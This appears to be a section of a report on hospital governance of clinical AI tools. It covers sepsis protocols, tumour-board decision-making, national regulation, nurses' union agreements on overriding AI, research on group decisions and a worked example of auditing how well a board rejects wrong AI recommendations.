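| 06:00 | The doctor examines her again | The time of the next check | Whether to continue treatment |

Most of the fixed steps are quick, carry little risk and are easy to forget on a busy night. The steps left to judgement depend on what staff find at the bedside and what the woman tells them. The protocol also needs an exception for emergencies. If her blood pressure falls sharply, the doctor should start treatment without waiting for a second opinion.

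Research on sepsis care without AI gives some support for dividing the work this way. *A Randomized Trial of Protocol-Based Care for Early Septic Shock* (ProCESS Investigators, 2014) compared two detailed treatment protocols with usual care in 1,341 emergency patients in the United States. After 60 days, 21.0% and 18.2% of patients in the two protocol groups had died, as had 18.9% of those whose doctors chose the treatment themselves. These differences could be due to chance.

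Staff had already recognised septic shock in all of these patients, so the trial didn't test protocols for recognising it. Kahn, Davis and colleagues (2019) studied New York, which had ordered its hospitals to adopt protocols for both recognising and treating sepsis. Deaths fell more there than in four comparison states. Other changes in New York may have contributed, but the two results are compatible with the view that protocols should fix the early steps more tightly than the later ones.

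### Who may decide, and how views are combined

The illustration leaves out what happens if the three still disagree. Policies on AI often call for a "human in the loop", someone who can step in when the system is wrong. Morgan and colleagues argue that "team in the loop" describes hospitals better, because clinicians question each other and share decisions. They examine how such teams work using a framework by Elinor Ostrom, a political scientist known for studying how communities manage shared resources. Ostrom sorted the rules that shape a group's behaviour, including unwritten ones, into seven kinds.

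| Kind of rule | Question for a team that uses AI |
|---|---|
| Position | What roles are there, and does anyone have the job of questioning the AI? |
| Boundary | Who can join the team, and with what training? |
| Choice | What may each person do? |
| Information | What does each person know about the patient and the tool? |
| Aggregation | How do several views become one decision? |
| Payoff | Who gains or loses by speaking up? |
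| Scope | Which outcomes do guidelines and budgets allow? |

In the sepsis example, the choice rule lets the nurse demand a second opinion but not prescribe antibiotics. The information rule requires the nurse to give a personal view as well as the score. But the protocol has no aggregation rule for settling a lasting disagreement, so the decision would probably fall to the most senior doctor.

In medical teams, members' views usually carry different weight according to rank. Each patient admitted to an NHS hospital has a named consultant, who is responsible for their care. A team can also put a decision to a vote of everyone present, as the heart-pump hospital did.

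A hospital has to decide how the AI's output counts toward a decision. In the ScreenTrustCAD trial, a flag from the AI could start a consensus discussion just as a radiologist's could, but the radiologists alone decided whether to recall the woman. If the trial had instead used a majority vote of two radiologists and the AI, the AI would have decided every case where the radiologists disagreed.

Position and payoff rules can discourage people from learning about a tool's faults. An NHS report that Morgan and colleagues cite found that hospitals struggled to keep data specialists, partly because they paid them on administrative or clerical scales. Few of these specialists held senior posts, although they could help clinicians question AI output at team meetings. Senior doctors have reasons to train junior colleagues, who share the workload and learn from their mistakes, but a doctor who spends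 the same time studying an AI system's errors may get much less in return.

Morgan and colleagues built their example mainly from published literature and didn't observe teams at work. A hospital can use the framework to find missing rules, but not to determine which rules lead to better care.

### Local practice and rules from above

Some of the rules hospitals follow on AI come from national regulation. Ganesh and colleagues interviewed 22 people between March 2024 and March 2025, mostly radiologists and medical physicists, to find out how local AI governance fits with that regulation. Half worked in the United States and half in the UK. Their 15 institutions handled AI very differently, and practice was not noticeably more uniform in the UK, despite its more centralised health service.

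In England, the government paid for AI stroke detection across the NHS, but hospitals introduced the tools with whatever staff and expertise they had. One UK radiologist worried that places without enough resources were introducing them in a "slightly dodgy" way. Another said some colleagues had switched a stroke tool off because nobody had involved them beforehand.

National rules can also prevent careful local review. One UK radiologist said that NHS purchasing procedures made staff score vendors' written evidence, with no real way to compare the tools on the hospital's own images. Approval can also give false reassurance. A radiologist who had already introduced several tools believed that a CE mark, which shows that a product meets European requirements, meant a tool would work on local patients.

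Local committees have to decide how strict to be. At some hospitals, committees worked like a "toll booth" and turned away tools they thought wouldn't be useful. One US committee elsewhere rarely rejected a tool outright because its members feared that staff would "find ways to go around it". Staff can also get around rules about single patients by clicking past a protocol they find unreasonable.

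The people interviewed wanted clearer guidance from fewer organisations, but also the freedom to test tools on their own patients. A national body could meet both wishes by requiring every hospital to run a local test and letting each one set its own threshold. It would still have to decide who does the work. Volunteers did much of it, including some medical students and trainees, and participants disagreed about whether departments, hospitals or a national body should monitor performance.

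Nearly all the US participants worked at academic medical centres, which tend to adopt technology early and have more resources. Ganesh and colleagues also looked for people with governance experience, so ordinary hospitals may have even less local review.

### What the law requires

Texas Senate Bill 1188 took effect in September 2025. Ulizio and colleagues explain that health workers must now disclose any use of AI for diagnosis and closely review all records that AI generates. The law doesn't require them to follow the AI or to get a second opinion. Patient advocates and ethicists in the Houston groups generally favoured telling patients, but doctors worried about overwhelming them. One participant asked whether a surgeon should also need permission for each type of suture.

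A US federal rule under Section 1557 of the Affordable Care Act bars hospitals that receive federal health funding from discriminating through "patient care decision support tools". Since May 2025, the rule has also required them to make reasonable efforts to identify tools that use race, colour, national origin, sex, age or disability as an input, and to reduce the resulting risk of discrimination. It applies to paper flowcharts as well as AI, so a hospital can't avoid the duty by turning an AI score into a written protocol.

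The EU's AI Act goes furthest on human oversight. For high-risk systems, which include many medical devices, Article 14 requires developers to design them so that people can understand their limits, watch for automation bias, and disregard or reverse their output. Article 26 requires the hospital to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. The Act requires two people to confirm a result separately only for certain systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other physical features, so one suitable person is enough for a sepsis alert.

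These duties don't apply yet. The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026) reports that amendments in force since 27 July postponed the high-risk requirements to 2 December 2027 and 2 August 2028. The later date applies to AI in products that other EU safety laws already regulate, which probably includes most AI medical devices.

### Who answers for a group's decision?

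Almost everyone Ganesh and colleagues interviewed thought the clinician who uses the AI has final responsibility for what happens to the patient. They usually meant the person who signed the report or acted on it. Ganesh and colleagues warn that this could put clinicians in a "moral crumple zone". The term comes from Madeleine Elish, who also co-wrote the Sepsis Watch study. It describes a person who takes the blame for a system they barely control, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash.

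Responsibility for a group's decision is harder to assign. Under the *Bolam* test, named after a 1957 case, a doctor in England and Wales generally isn't negligent if a responsible body of doctors would have acted in the same way. Morgan and colleagues explain that each member of a multidisciplinary team may remain liable for their own field, even if a senior doctor is accountable for the overall decision. Junior members also carry some liability, according to their role.

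At a tumour board, the radiologist would be responsible for the reading of the scan and the oncologist for the advice on drugs. An AI treatment recommendation may draw on both fields, so each member may assume that someone else has checked it. The board could avoid this by recording who checked which parts of the recommendation.

Participants in the Houston groups disagreed about how far responsibility should extend beyond the clinician. Some feared that clinicians would catch fewer mistakes if they weren't accountable, or that shared accountability would leave patients unsure who was responsible for their care. One clinician replied that if a model breaks after six months and the health system hasn't monitored it, the health system is accountable too. A hospital can give every patient one responsible doctor and still be accountable for a tool it failed to monitor.

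### What nurses' unions have negotiated

Several US labour agreements from 2025 and 2026 cover AI. Some protect a nurse's right to disagree with an AI recommendation, while others give staff a role in reviewing AI tools.

| Agreement | Disagreeing with an AI recommendation | Joining tool review |
|---|---|---|
| Kaiser Permanente and the Alliance of Health Care Unions, 2025 | People can evaluate and intervene "as appropriate" | A joint task force makes recommendations |
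| NewYork-Presbyterian, Manhattan, 2026 | A nurse who disagrees may use clinical judgement | None reported |
| NewYork-Presbyterian Brooklyn Methodist, 2026 | Provisions protect nurses' clinical judgement | None reported |
| University of California, 2025 | None reported | Nurses have a central role in selecting, designing and validating tools |
| Sutter Davis, California, 2025 | None reported | Nurses have a say in how the hospital introduces AI |

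The NewYork-Presbyterian contract ended a six-week strike in February 2026. The source for its terms is Schreiber (2026), *NYSNA pushes through sellout to end nurses’ strike at NewYork-Presbyterian Hospital*, an article on a socialist website that strongly opposes the union's leaders. Fortune (2026) reports that about 10,500 nurses at Montefiore and Mount Sinai had ratified contracts with AI protections earlier that month. The nurses' union NYSNA lists similar safeguards in the Brooklyn Methodist contract.

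A right to use clinical judgement resembles the advice-only rule. It probably matters most if a manager wants to discipline a nurse for not following the AI, but it doesn't oblige anyone else to act on the nurse's view. If the nurse thinks the woman has sepsis but the system gives her a low score, the nurse still needs a doctor to prescribe the antibiotics.

The California agreements involve nurses earlier. National Nurses United describes the University of California terms in *UC nurses ratify new four-year contract* and the Sutter agreement in *Davis nurses approve first contract*. The University of California (2026) has published its contract, which runs until January 2030. The "central role" in the university's terms could mean anything from a vote on each purchase to a seat at an occasional meeting, so its value depends on how the university applies it.

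Some announcements are even vaguer. The Michigan Nurses Association lists "guardrails on AI and technology" among the terms at Munson Medical Center in Traverse City, and Interlochen Public Radio (2026) quotes the same phrase. The phrase could mean a right to override AI, a place on a committee, or only advance notice of new tools.

The Kaiser agreement is the best documented, because Kochan, Kelly and Minster (2026) observed the talks and published the text in *Negotiating to Work in Partnership on AI*. The Alliance represents about 62,000 Kaiser employees, from nurses to service staff. Negotiators disagreed over the word "override". Managers pointed out that the law requires licensed clinicians to make their own decisions, which implied that they could already overrule an AI system. Union members asked about staff without a licence, who may also know from experience when a recommendation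 is wrong. The final text promises "human evaluation and the ability to intervene, as appropriate", but doesn't define when intervening is appropriate.

The agreement also sets up a task force of five union and five management members to discuss technology that affects two or more of Kaiser's regional markets. The task force can raise concerns and recommend changes, but it has no power to block a tool. Union negotiators wanted workers involved from the moment someone defines the problem a tool should solve. Managers questioned whether that was practical, given confidentiality and Kaiser's decentralised purchasing. The union side also repeatedly asked for a list of AI tools already in use, and managers said compiling one might not be feasible. Without that list, the task force will struggle to know which tools staff might need to override.

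## What makes a forum work well, and how can a hospital tell?

A nurse may have a contractual right to disagree with an AI system but still say nothing at a meeting. Whether that right helps a patient depends on who speaks, what they know, how tired they are, and whether anyone later checks the result. Most research on these questions predates today's AI tools, and much of it comes from tumour boards that used no AI or from experiments with students. This research is more useful for identifying what goes wrong in group decisions than for estimating how much any particular remedy helps.

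### What only one person in the room knows

Suppose a tumour board is deciding whether the 58-year-old woman should have an operation soon. All four people at the meeting have read her registration form, which lists three facts in favour of operating. Each of them also knows a different fact against operating that isn't on the form. For example, the nurse knows that the woman gets breathless on the stairs, and the radiologist remembers an older scan from another hospital. If all the facts matter equally, each person sees three reasons to operate and one not to. Together they have three reasons to operate and four not to, but they will discover this only if everyone mentions the fact that only they know.

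Psychologists call this a hidden profile. In *Pooling of Unshared Information in Group Decision Making*, Stasser and Titus (1985) tested it with groups of four students, who chose among three invented candidates for student president. Candidate A had eight good points and the other two had four each. When every student read everything, 83% of 18 groups chose A. In another 38 groups, each student read all of A's bad points but only two of the eight good ones, and no two members read the same pair. Only 18% of these groups chose A, even though they had all the information between them and the researchers had warned them that other members might know different things.

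Discussion mostly strengthened the view that the largest faction already held. The seven groups that chose A had all started with at least two members who preferred A. Stasser and Titus had expected groups to discuss the candidates more thoroughly if their members initially disagreed about the other two, but those groups chose A no more often than the others.

Medical teams can overlook facts that only one member knows. In *Decision Making of Clinical Teams* (Christensen, Larson and colleagues, 2000), 24 teams of a resident, an intern and a medical student diagnosed two invented patients. Each member first watched a different version of an interview with an actor playing the patient. The teams talked more about the facts that appeared in every version, and made more wrong diagnoses when the crucial fact appeared in only one. *Diagnosing groups* (Larson, Christensen and colleagues, 1998) found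 that three-person teams of physicians became more accurate when members brought up facts that the others didn't know, while bringing up facts that everyone knew did not help.

*Interpersonal heart rate synchrony predicts effective information processing* cites a meta-analysis of 65 hidden-profile studies, in which groups were eight times less likely to reach the best decision than when everyone had all the information. Larger groups talked longer but spent a greater share of the time on what everyone already knew, so inviting more people is not a reliable remedy. These experiments don't show how often a hospital's own boards have this problem, because the researchers arranged the facts so that the shared ones were misleading.

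An AI recommendation could make a hidden profile harder or easier to solve. If the AI is given only the woman's registration form, it has the same three reasons to operate as everyone else. Its advice then adds no new facts, though it may look like a fifth opinion. An AI that processes the whole record might find something everyone had overlooked. The board can ask what information the AI was given, and whether anyone knows something that was missing from it.

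### A private view first, then the AI's

A board could ask members to write down their own view before anyone speaks. This stops the first speaker, or the AI, from influencing everyone else's initial view. It also shows the chair who disagrees.

But people can become attached to a first view. In one experiment in Greitemeyer and Schulz-Hardt's *Preference-consistent evaluation of information in the hidden profile paradigm*, participants received part of the information about some job candidates, then read a record of a discussion that covered all of it. They still hardly ever solved the hidden profiles. The researchers attribute this to people judging new facts in a way that favors the choice they already prefer.

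A bare vote also leaves out the facts behind it. *Group decisions based on confidence weighted majority voting* gives the example of three people judging a suspect. They all know the same two incriminating facts, and each knows a different fact in the suspect's favour. All three would vote guilty, although together they know three facts that favour the suspect and only two that incriminate. Tumour board members could therefore write down their view and one fact they think the others may not have.

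There is less agreement about when to show the AI's recommendation. The Mainz board had to decide before seeing it, but in the earlier experiment with deliberately wrong advice, radiologists followed the advice almost as often when they had formed their own view first. *Large Language Models in Clinical Trial Recruitment* (Qian, 2026) describes a meta-analysis of 52 studies in which clinicians who considered AI output alongside their own assessment did better than those who worked in a sequential hand-off. Clinicians and AI together outperformed both the clinician alone and the AI alone less often than the researchers had expected.

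None of this establishes when a group should see the AI's output, and the best time may depend on what the AI is for. If it looks for missing tests, someone needs the output before the meeting, in time to find the results. If it recommends a treatment, a sensible compromise is for members to write down their views and the facts they have, see the recommendation, and only then agree on a decision. They then see it after thinking about the patient themselves but before defending a decision to their colleagues.

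If a board spends 30 seconds on written views for each of 26 patients, the meeting runs 13 minutes longer. The board might ask for written views only when a treatment is hard to reverse or members are likely to disagree about a patient.

### Do groups use AI advice better than individuals?

Some of the most direct experiments on groups using AI took place outside medicine. In *Are Two Heads Better Than One in AI-Assisted Decision Making?*, Chiang, Lu and colleagues (2023) asked lay people to judge whether defendants would reoffend. Groups relied on the AI more than individuals did, whether the AI was right or wrong. When groups did overturn wrong advice, they were more confident than individuals who did so. Adding a second person to a review therefore doesn't guarantee that it will be more sceptical.

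The same team tested a possible remedy in *Enhancing AI-Assisted Group Decision Making through LLM-Powered Devil's Advocate* (2024), again with lay people. A language model joined the group as a devil's advocate and argued against either the AI recommendation or the majority's opinion. The versions that challenged the recommendation showed some promise in helping groups rely on the AI more appropriately, and groups usually didn't find that the task took much more effort. A hospital could give the role to a staff member instead, but the experiment doesn't show whether someone who has to keep working with the group would argue as freely.

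In *Human–AI collectives most accurately diagnose clinical vignettes*, Zöller, Berger and colleagues (2025) combined 40,762 sets of possible diagnoses from physicians with those of five language models on 2,133 written cases. Mixed groups of physicians and models were more accurate than either physicians or models alone, largely because physicians and models made different kinds of mistakes.

In that study, the researchers used a computer to pool answers that physicians had given separately, without discussion. Every physician worked from the same written case, so none had information the others lacked. The result is a good reason to collect independent diagnoses, but it provides little evidence about what happens when a consultant, a nurse and an AI system disagree in a meeting.

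No one appears to have published a 2026 successor that gives clinicians AI advice and compares those who discuss patients in a group with those who work alone. In the London screening study, pairs of readers arbitrated with AI advice, but no individual readers did so for comparison.

### Missing results and missing people

A group can't discuss a test result that hasn't arrived. *A multicentre cross‐sectional observational study of cancer multidisciplinary teams* (Soukup, Lamb and colleagues, 2020) analysed 822 case discussions by breast, colorectal and gynaecological cancer teams at three English hospitals, drawn from ten filmed meetings of each team. It left out each team's first two filmed meetings so that members could get used to the camera.

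A second analysis of these films, Soukup, Lamb and colleagues (2022), *Cancer multidisciplinary team meetings*, counted practical problems. About 41% of discussions had at least one. These were some of the most important:

| Problem | Discussions affected |
|---|---|
| Pathology or radiology results were not ready | 123 |
| Someone needed for the decision was absent | 107 |
| Nobody present had seen the patient | 40 |
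| Patient's notes were missing | 36 |
| The side of the lesion was mixed up | 7 |

Discussions with administrative problems tended to have poorer information. They also tended to have more questions and answers, probably because members were trying to work out what was missing. The link with information quality was weak (a correlation of −0.15, where −1 would be a perfect inverse relationship). The researchers adjusted for the complexity of each patient's illness, but they couldn't show that the missing results caused the poorer discussions.

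These gaps matter more when a board uses AI, because a language model can produce a fluent treatment plan from a file that lacks the pathology report. The coordinator could hold back the AI's treatment advice until the essential results are in, and the board could postpone discussing the patient if waiting is safe. When nobody present has met the patient, the board also can't tell whether the AI's account matches the person.

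A missing specialist can have a similar effect. If the AI recommends radiotherapy and no radiotherapy specialist attends, the others may agree because they don't know enough to object. The recommendation would then look better checked than it was.

### The chair, and the people who say least

A chair can ask what each person knows, stop one member from dominating, and make sure the group reaches a clear decision. In the physician teams that Larson and colleagues studied, leaders asked more questions than other members. Over time, they also became more likely to repeat facts that only one person had known at first. Repeating a fact that someone mentioned quietly gives the group another chance to consider it before deciding.

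A chair who is also arguing for a treatment will find it hard to chair the discussion well. Soukup, Petrides and colleagues (2016), in *The anatomy of clinical decision-making in multidisciplinary cancer meetings*, analysed 1,045 case discussions by four London teams, all chaired by surgeons. When surgeons contributed more to the discussion of a case, observers tended to score the chairing lower. The correlation was only −0.19, so many surgeons probably did both jobs well.

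Another London study shows how hard it can be to improve chairing and to measure it. Soukup, Gandamihardja and colleagues (2019), in *Do multidisciplinary cancer care teams suffer decision-making fatigue*, followed one breast cancer team through 30 meetings. After ten meetings run as usual, the 15-member team formally appointed a chair and moved its seats from lecture-theatre rows to a U shape so that people could see each other. The average score for members' contributions rose from 17.16 to 22.13 out of 30.

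Giving someone the job of chair could account for up to four points of this five-point improvement, because one of the six items in the score rates the chair's contribution from 1 to 5. The score later fell to 18.81. Members said the seating had helped, but rotating the role of chair had caused friction because they accepted some people in the role more readily than others. They also described "chairing fatigue", and suggested handing the job to someone else halfway through.

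Junior staff and nurses may know something that would change a decision, but Soukup and colleagues note that cancer meetings often give too little attention to nurses' input and patients' personal circumstances. In their data, a group of inputs that included nurses' contributions and patients' views helped predict whether a team reached a decision at the first discussion. Deciding then can spare the patient another week's wait, though the decision may still be wrong.

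There is little direct evidence that less hierarchy helps patients. The National Academies describe a study by Feiger and Schmitt of four long-term care teams, in which the less hierarchical a team's conversations were, the better its patients did. With only four teams, that exact order would occur by chance one time in 24. The National Academies also say that hierarchy can undermine analysis but may help a team coordinate its work, so a hospital may want an open discussion followed by a clear decision from someone with authority.

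Rank is also a poor guide to who has the crucial fact. The review *Collective intelligence in medical decision-making* reports that clinicians' experience made no significant difference to accuracy in Christensen's teams. A chair could ask the most junior person first, before a consultant has endorsed or dismissed the AI recommendation. The question should be specific. A nurse can answer "What have you seen that isn't in the file?" more easily than "Does anyone disagree?", which is likely to be met with silence.

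### Time, and a ten-minute break

Long meetings make all of this harder. One team member quoted by Soukup and colleagues said that meetings sometimes covered up to 70 patients after a full day of clinics, and asked, "Would you want to be number 70?"

In the filmed meetings, members asked an average of 7.15 questions per patient in the first half and 5.22 in the second. The average score for their contributions fell from 13.10 to 10.64, while negative reactions such as disagreement and tension became more common. Patients discussed later had simpler cases, which needed less discussion, but this doesn't seem to explain the whole decline. After the researchers adjusted for complexity and several other factors, the contribution score still fell by 0.07 with each decision, or almost three points over 40 patients.

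The breast team that had changed its seating also tried a ten-minute break for drinks and snacks, usually after about 90 minutes. Observers scored the information presented and the members' contributions, each on a scale from 6 to 30.

| Average score | First half | Second half |
|---|---|---|
| Information, no break | 16.36 | 15.10 |
| Information, with break | 16.00 | 15.94 |
| Contributions, no break | 22.67 | 21.52 |
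| Contributions, with break | 17.66 | 19.85 |

The break seems to have stopped the decline during the meeting. But even after the break, contributions scored lower than in the second half of meetings without one. The trouble with chairing or the growing workload may explain the lower scores. The team discussed 467 patients in the ten meetings without a break and 522 in the ten with one.

Soukup and colleagues point out that the break didn't make meetings longer and suggest it made the team more efficient. But the average discussion fell from 3 minutes to 2 minutes 6 seconds, so the team may have made room for the break and the extra patients by spending less time on each patient. The study followed one team without a comparison group and measured discussion rather than patients' outcomes.

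A break is easy enough to try anyway. Adding an AI recommendation without removing something else is riskier for a board that has only two or three minutes per patient. A board could send simple cases through an agreed protocol, put difficult ones early in the meeting, and show AI output only where it might affect the decision.

### Finding out what happened afterwards

Members can't improve their judgement of AI advice if they never learn when they were wrong. Kane, Su and Luz (2019), in *Potential Applications of Machine Learning at Multidisciplinary Medical Team Meetings*, draw on ten years of research with eight teams at a large teaching hospital. They say making a decision can be difficult but getting feedback on its outcome is even harder.

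The records don't make it easier to tell how well a forum works. Kane and colleagues reproduce one that ends "Concordant. Reassure & DC", meaning that the test results agreed and the team would reassure and discharge the patient. A colleague can learn the plan from it, but not whether anyone had doubts. When one team tried a detailed form with tabs, tables and tick-boxes, the person filling it in eventually gave up and typed free text, partly for lack of time.

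A useful record of AI recommendations has to be short. It could contain the AI recommendation, the group's decision, and one reason if the two differ. The computer can automatically record the tool's version and the time of the output.

Software may also help a team study its own discussions. Hsu and colleagues describe TeamVision, an AI system that recorded who spoke and how people moved while 56 teams of nursing students practiced care in simulations. Students and teachers found its feedback useful and trustworthy, but a record of who spoke can't show whether a team made the right decision.

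### A monthly audit of right and wrong advice

A hospital can learn more by looking again at the four ways a review can end. In this invented example, a breast tumour board sees an AI treatment recommendation for each of 100 patients a month. Two outside specialists later judge whether each recommendation was right for the patient, using the information available at the time. They count a recommendation as right if the treatment was a reasonable choice, since a patient may have more than one.

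| Invented results | March | April | May |
|---|---|---|---|
| Right recommendation accepted | 76 | 62 | 90 |
| Right recommendation rejected | 4 | 18 | 5 |
| Wrong recommendation accepted | 4 | 18 | 1 |
| Wrong recommendation rejected | 16 | 2 | 4 |
| Override rate | 20% | 20% | 9% |
| Share of wrong recommendations rejected | 80% | 10% | 80% |
| Share of right recommendations rejected | 5% | 22.5% | 5.3% |

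The override rate is the share of all recommendations that the board rejected. In March, it was (4 + 16) ÷ 100, or 20%. The hospital can also calculate the share of wrong recommendations the board rejected, which was 16 ÷ (16 + 4), or 80%, and the share of right ones it rejected, which was 4 ÷ (4 + 76), or 5%.

March and April have the same override rate, but the board did far worse in April, when it rejected only two of 20 wrong recommendations and 18 of 80 right ones. In May, the board judged the advice about as well as in March, but the override rate fell by more than half because the AI made fewer wrong recommendations. A manager who saw only the rate might worry that the board had stopped checking. Concordance, at 80%, 80% and 91%, would be equally misleading because it is 100% minus the override rate.

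The same scoring works for the endoscopists described near the beginning. They rejected 36% of the wrong recommendations (55 of 154) and 19% of the right ones (165 of 880), for an overall override rate of 21%. A hospital that tracked only the overall rate would not know that they accepted almost two-thirds of the wrong recommendations.

### Making the audit affordable and fair

If two specialists each spent ten minutes on each of 100 patients, they would need more than 33 hours a month combined. The hospital could instead have them review all 20 rejected recommendations and a random 20 of the 80 that the board accepted, which would take a little over 13 hours. Each accepted recommendation in the sample represents four accepted recommendations, so if one of the 20 is wrong, the hospital estimates that the board accepted about four wrong recommendations in total, as in March.

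This estimate is rough. If the reviewers had found two wrong recommendations among the accepted cases instead of one, the estimated number of wrong recommendations accepted would rise to eight, and the share of wrong recommendations rejected would fall from 80% to 67%. But reviewing only the rejected cases would be worse, because the hospital would miss the wrong recommendations that everyone accepted.

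The reviewers shouldn't know which recommendation came from the AI, so someone should first rewrite both in the same short format. Reviewers also need to work separately before comparing answers. They will often disagree, as the Split graders did, so the hospital should have an "uncertain" category and report how many cases fall into it.

A good AI tool makes few errors, so one month is too short to judge the board that reviews its recommendations. In May, the board rejected four of only five wrong recommendations, or 80%, with a 95% confidence interval of about 28% to 99%. The hospital could look at serious errors every month but wait for six months or a year of data before deciding whether the board had improved.

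If a tool flags patients, the audit must also cover those it didn't flag. For a sepsis system, the hospital can check everyone who later develops sepsis and a random sample of the others.

The results should go back to the people who made the decisions. The London breast team held hour-long feedback sessions, with 20 minutes each for presenting the findings, discussing them and choosing what to change. Soukup and colleagues suggest that feedback after every five meetings might have worked better than after every ten. A board that meets weekly could hold a session that often by scheduling one about every month. It would probably learn more from discussing two wrong recommendations it had accepted than from seeing another percentage.

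### Delay, staff time and whether anyone carried out the decision

A board could reliably reject bad advice and still be too slow or expensive to be worthwhile. Suppose the hospital also compares a month before it introduced the AI with a month after. These numbers are invented too.

| Measure | Before AI | With AI |
|---|---|---|
| Median wait from referral to decision | 7 days | 9 days |
| Discussion per patient | 2.5 minutes | 4 minutes |
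| Staff time for 100 patients, with 11 people present | 46 hours | 73 hours |
| Decisions carried out within four weeks | 88 of 100 | 89 of 100 |

With 11 people in the room, an extra minute and a half per patient adds more than 27 hours of staff time a month. To judge whether this is worthwhile, the hospital needs to know what the board would have decided without the AI. If the board writes down a provisional decision before seeing the output, the reviewers can compare it with the final one. Suppose the AI led to five changes, four for the better and one for the worse. The hospital would be spending about nine hours of staff time for each net improvement, not counting preparation or the audit. That could be well worth the time if the changes prevented serious harm, but not if they were minor corrections that a coordinator could have made.

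The median wait can also hide long delays for a few patients. If most patients get a decision as quickly as before but a few wait three extra weeks because the AI recommended another scan, the median may barely change. The hospital should therefore also look at the longest waits and check whether the additional tests affected treatment.

Eleven decisions in the second month were not carried out within four weeks. Suppose five of those patients preferred another treatment, new results changed the plan for four, and nobody booked the treatment for the other two. Only the last two are clear failures. A hospital that made 100% its target might pressure patients to accept the board's first choice, or doctors to ignore new results.

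A before-and-after comparison can also mislead when other things change at the same time. At the London breast team, the workload rose and the chairing changed during the period when the break was introduced, so no one could separate the effects of the three changes. A hospital could reduce this problem by deciding at random each week whether the board sees the AI output, then comparing the two sets of weeks after six months. It would need ethical approval if this counts as research, and a rule that staff always act on an urgent safety warning, even in weeks when the board doesn't see the AI output.
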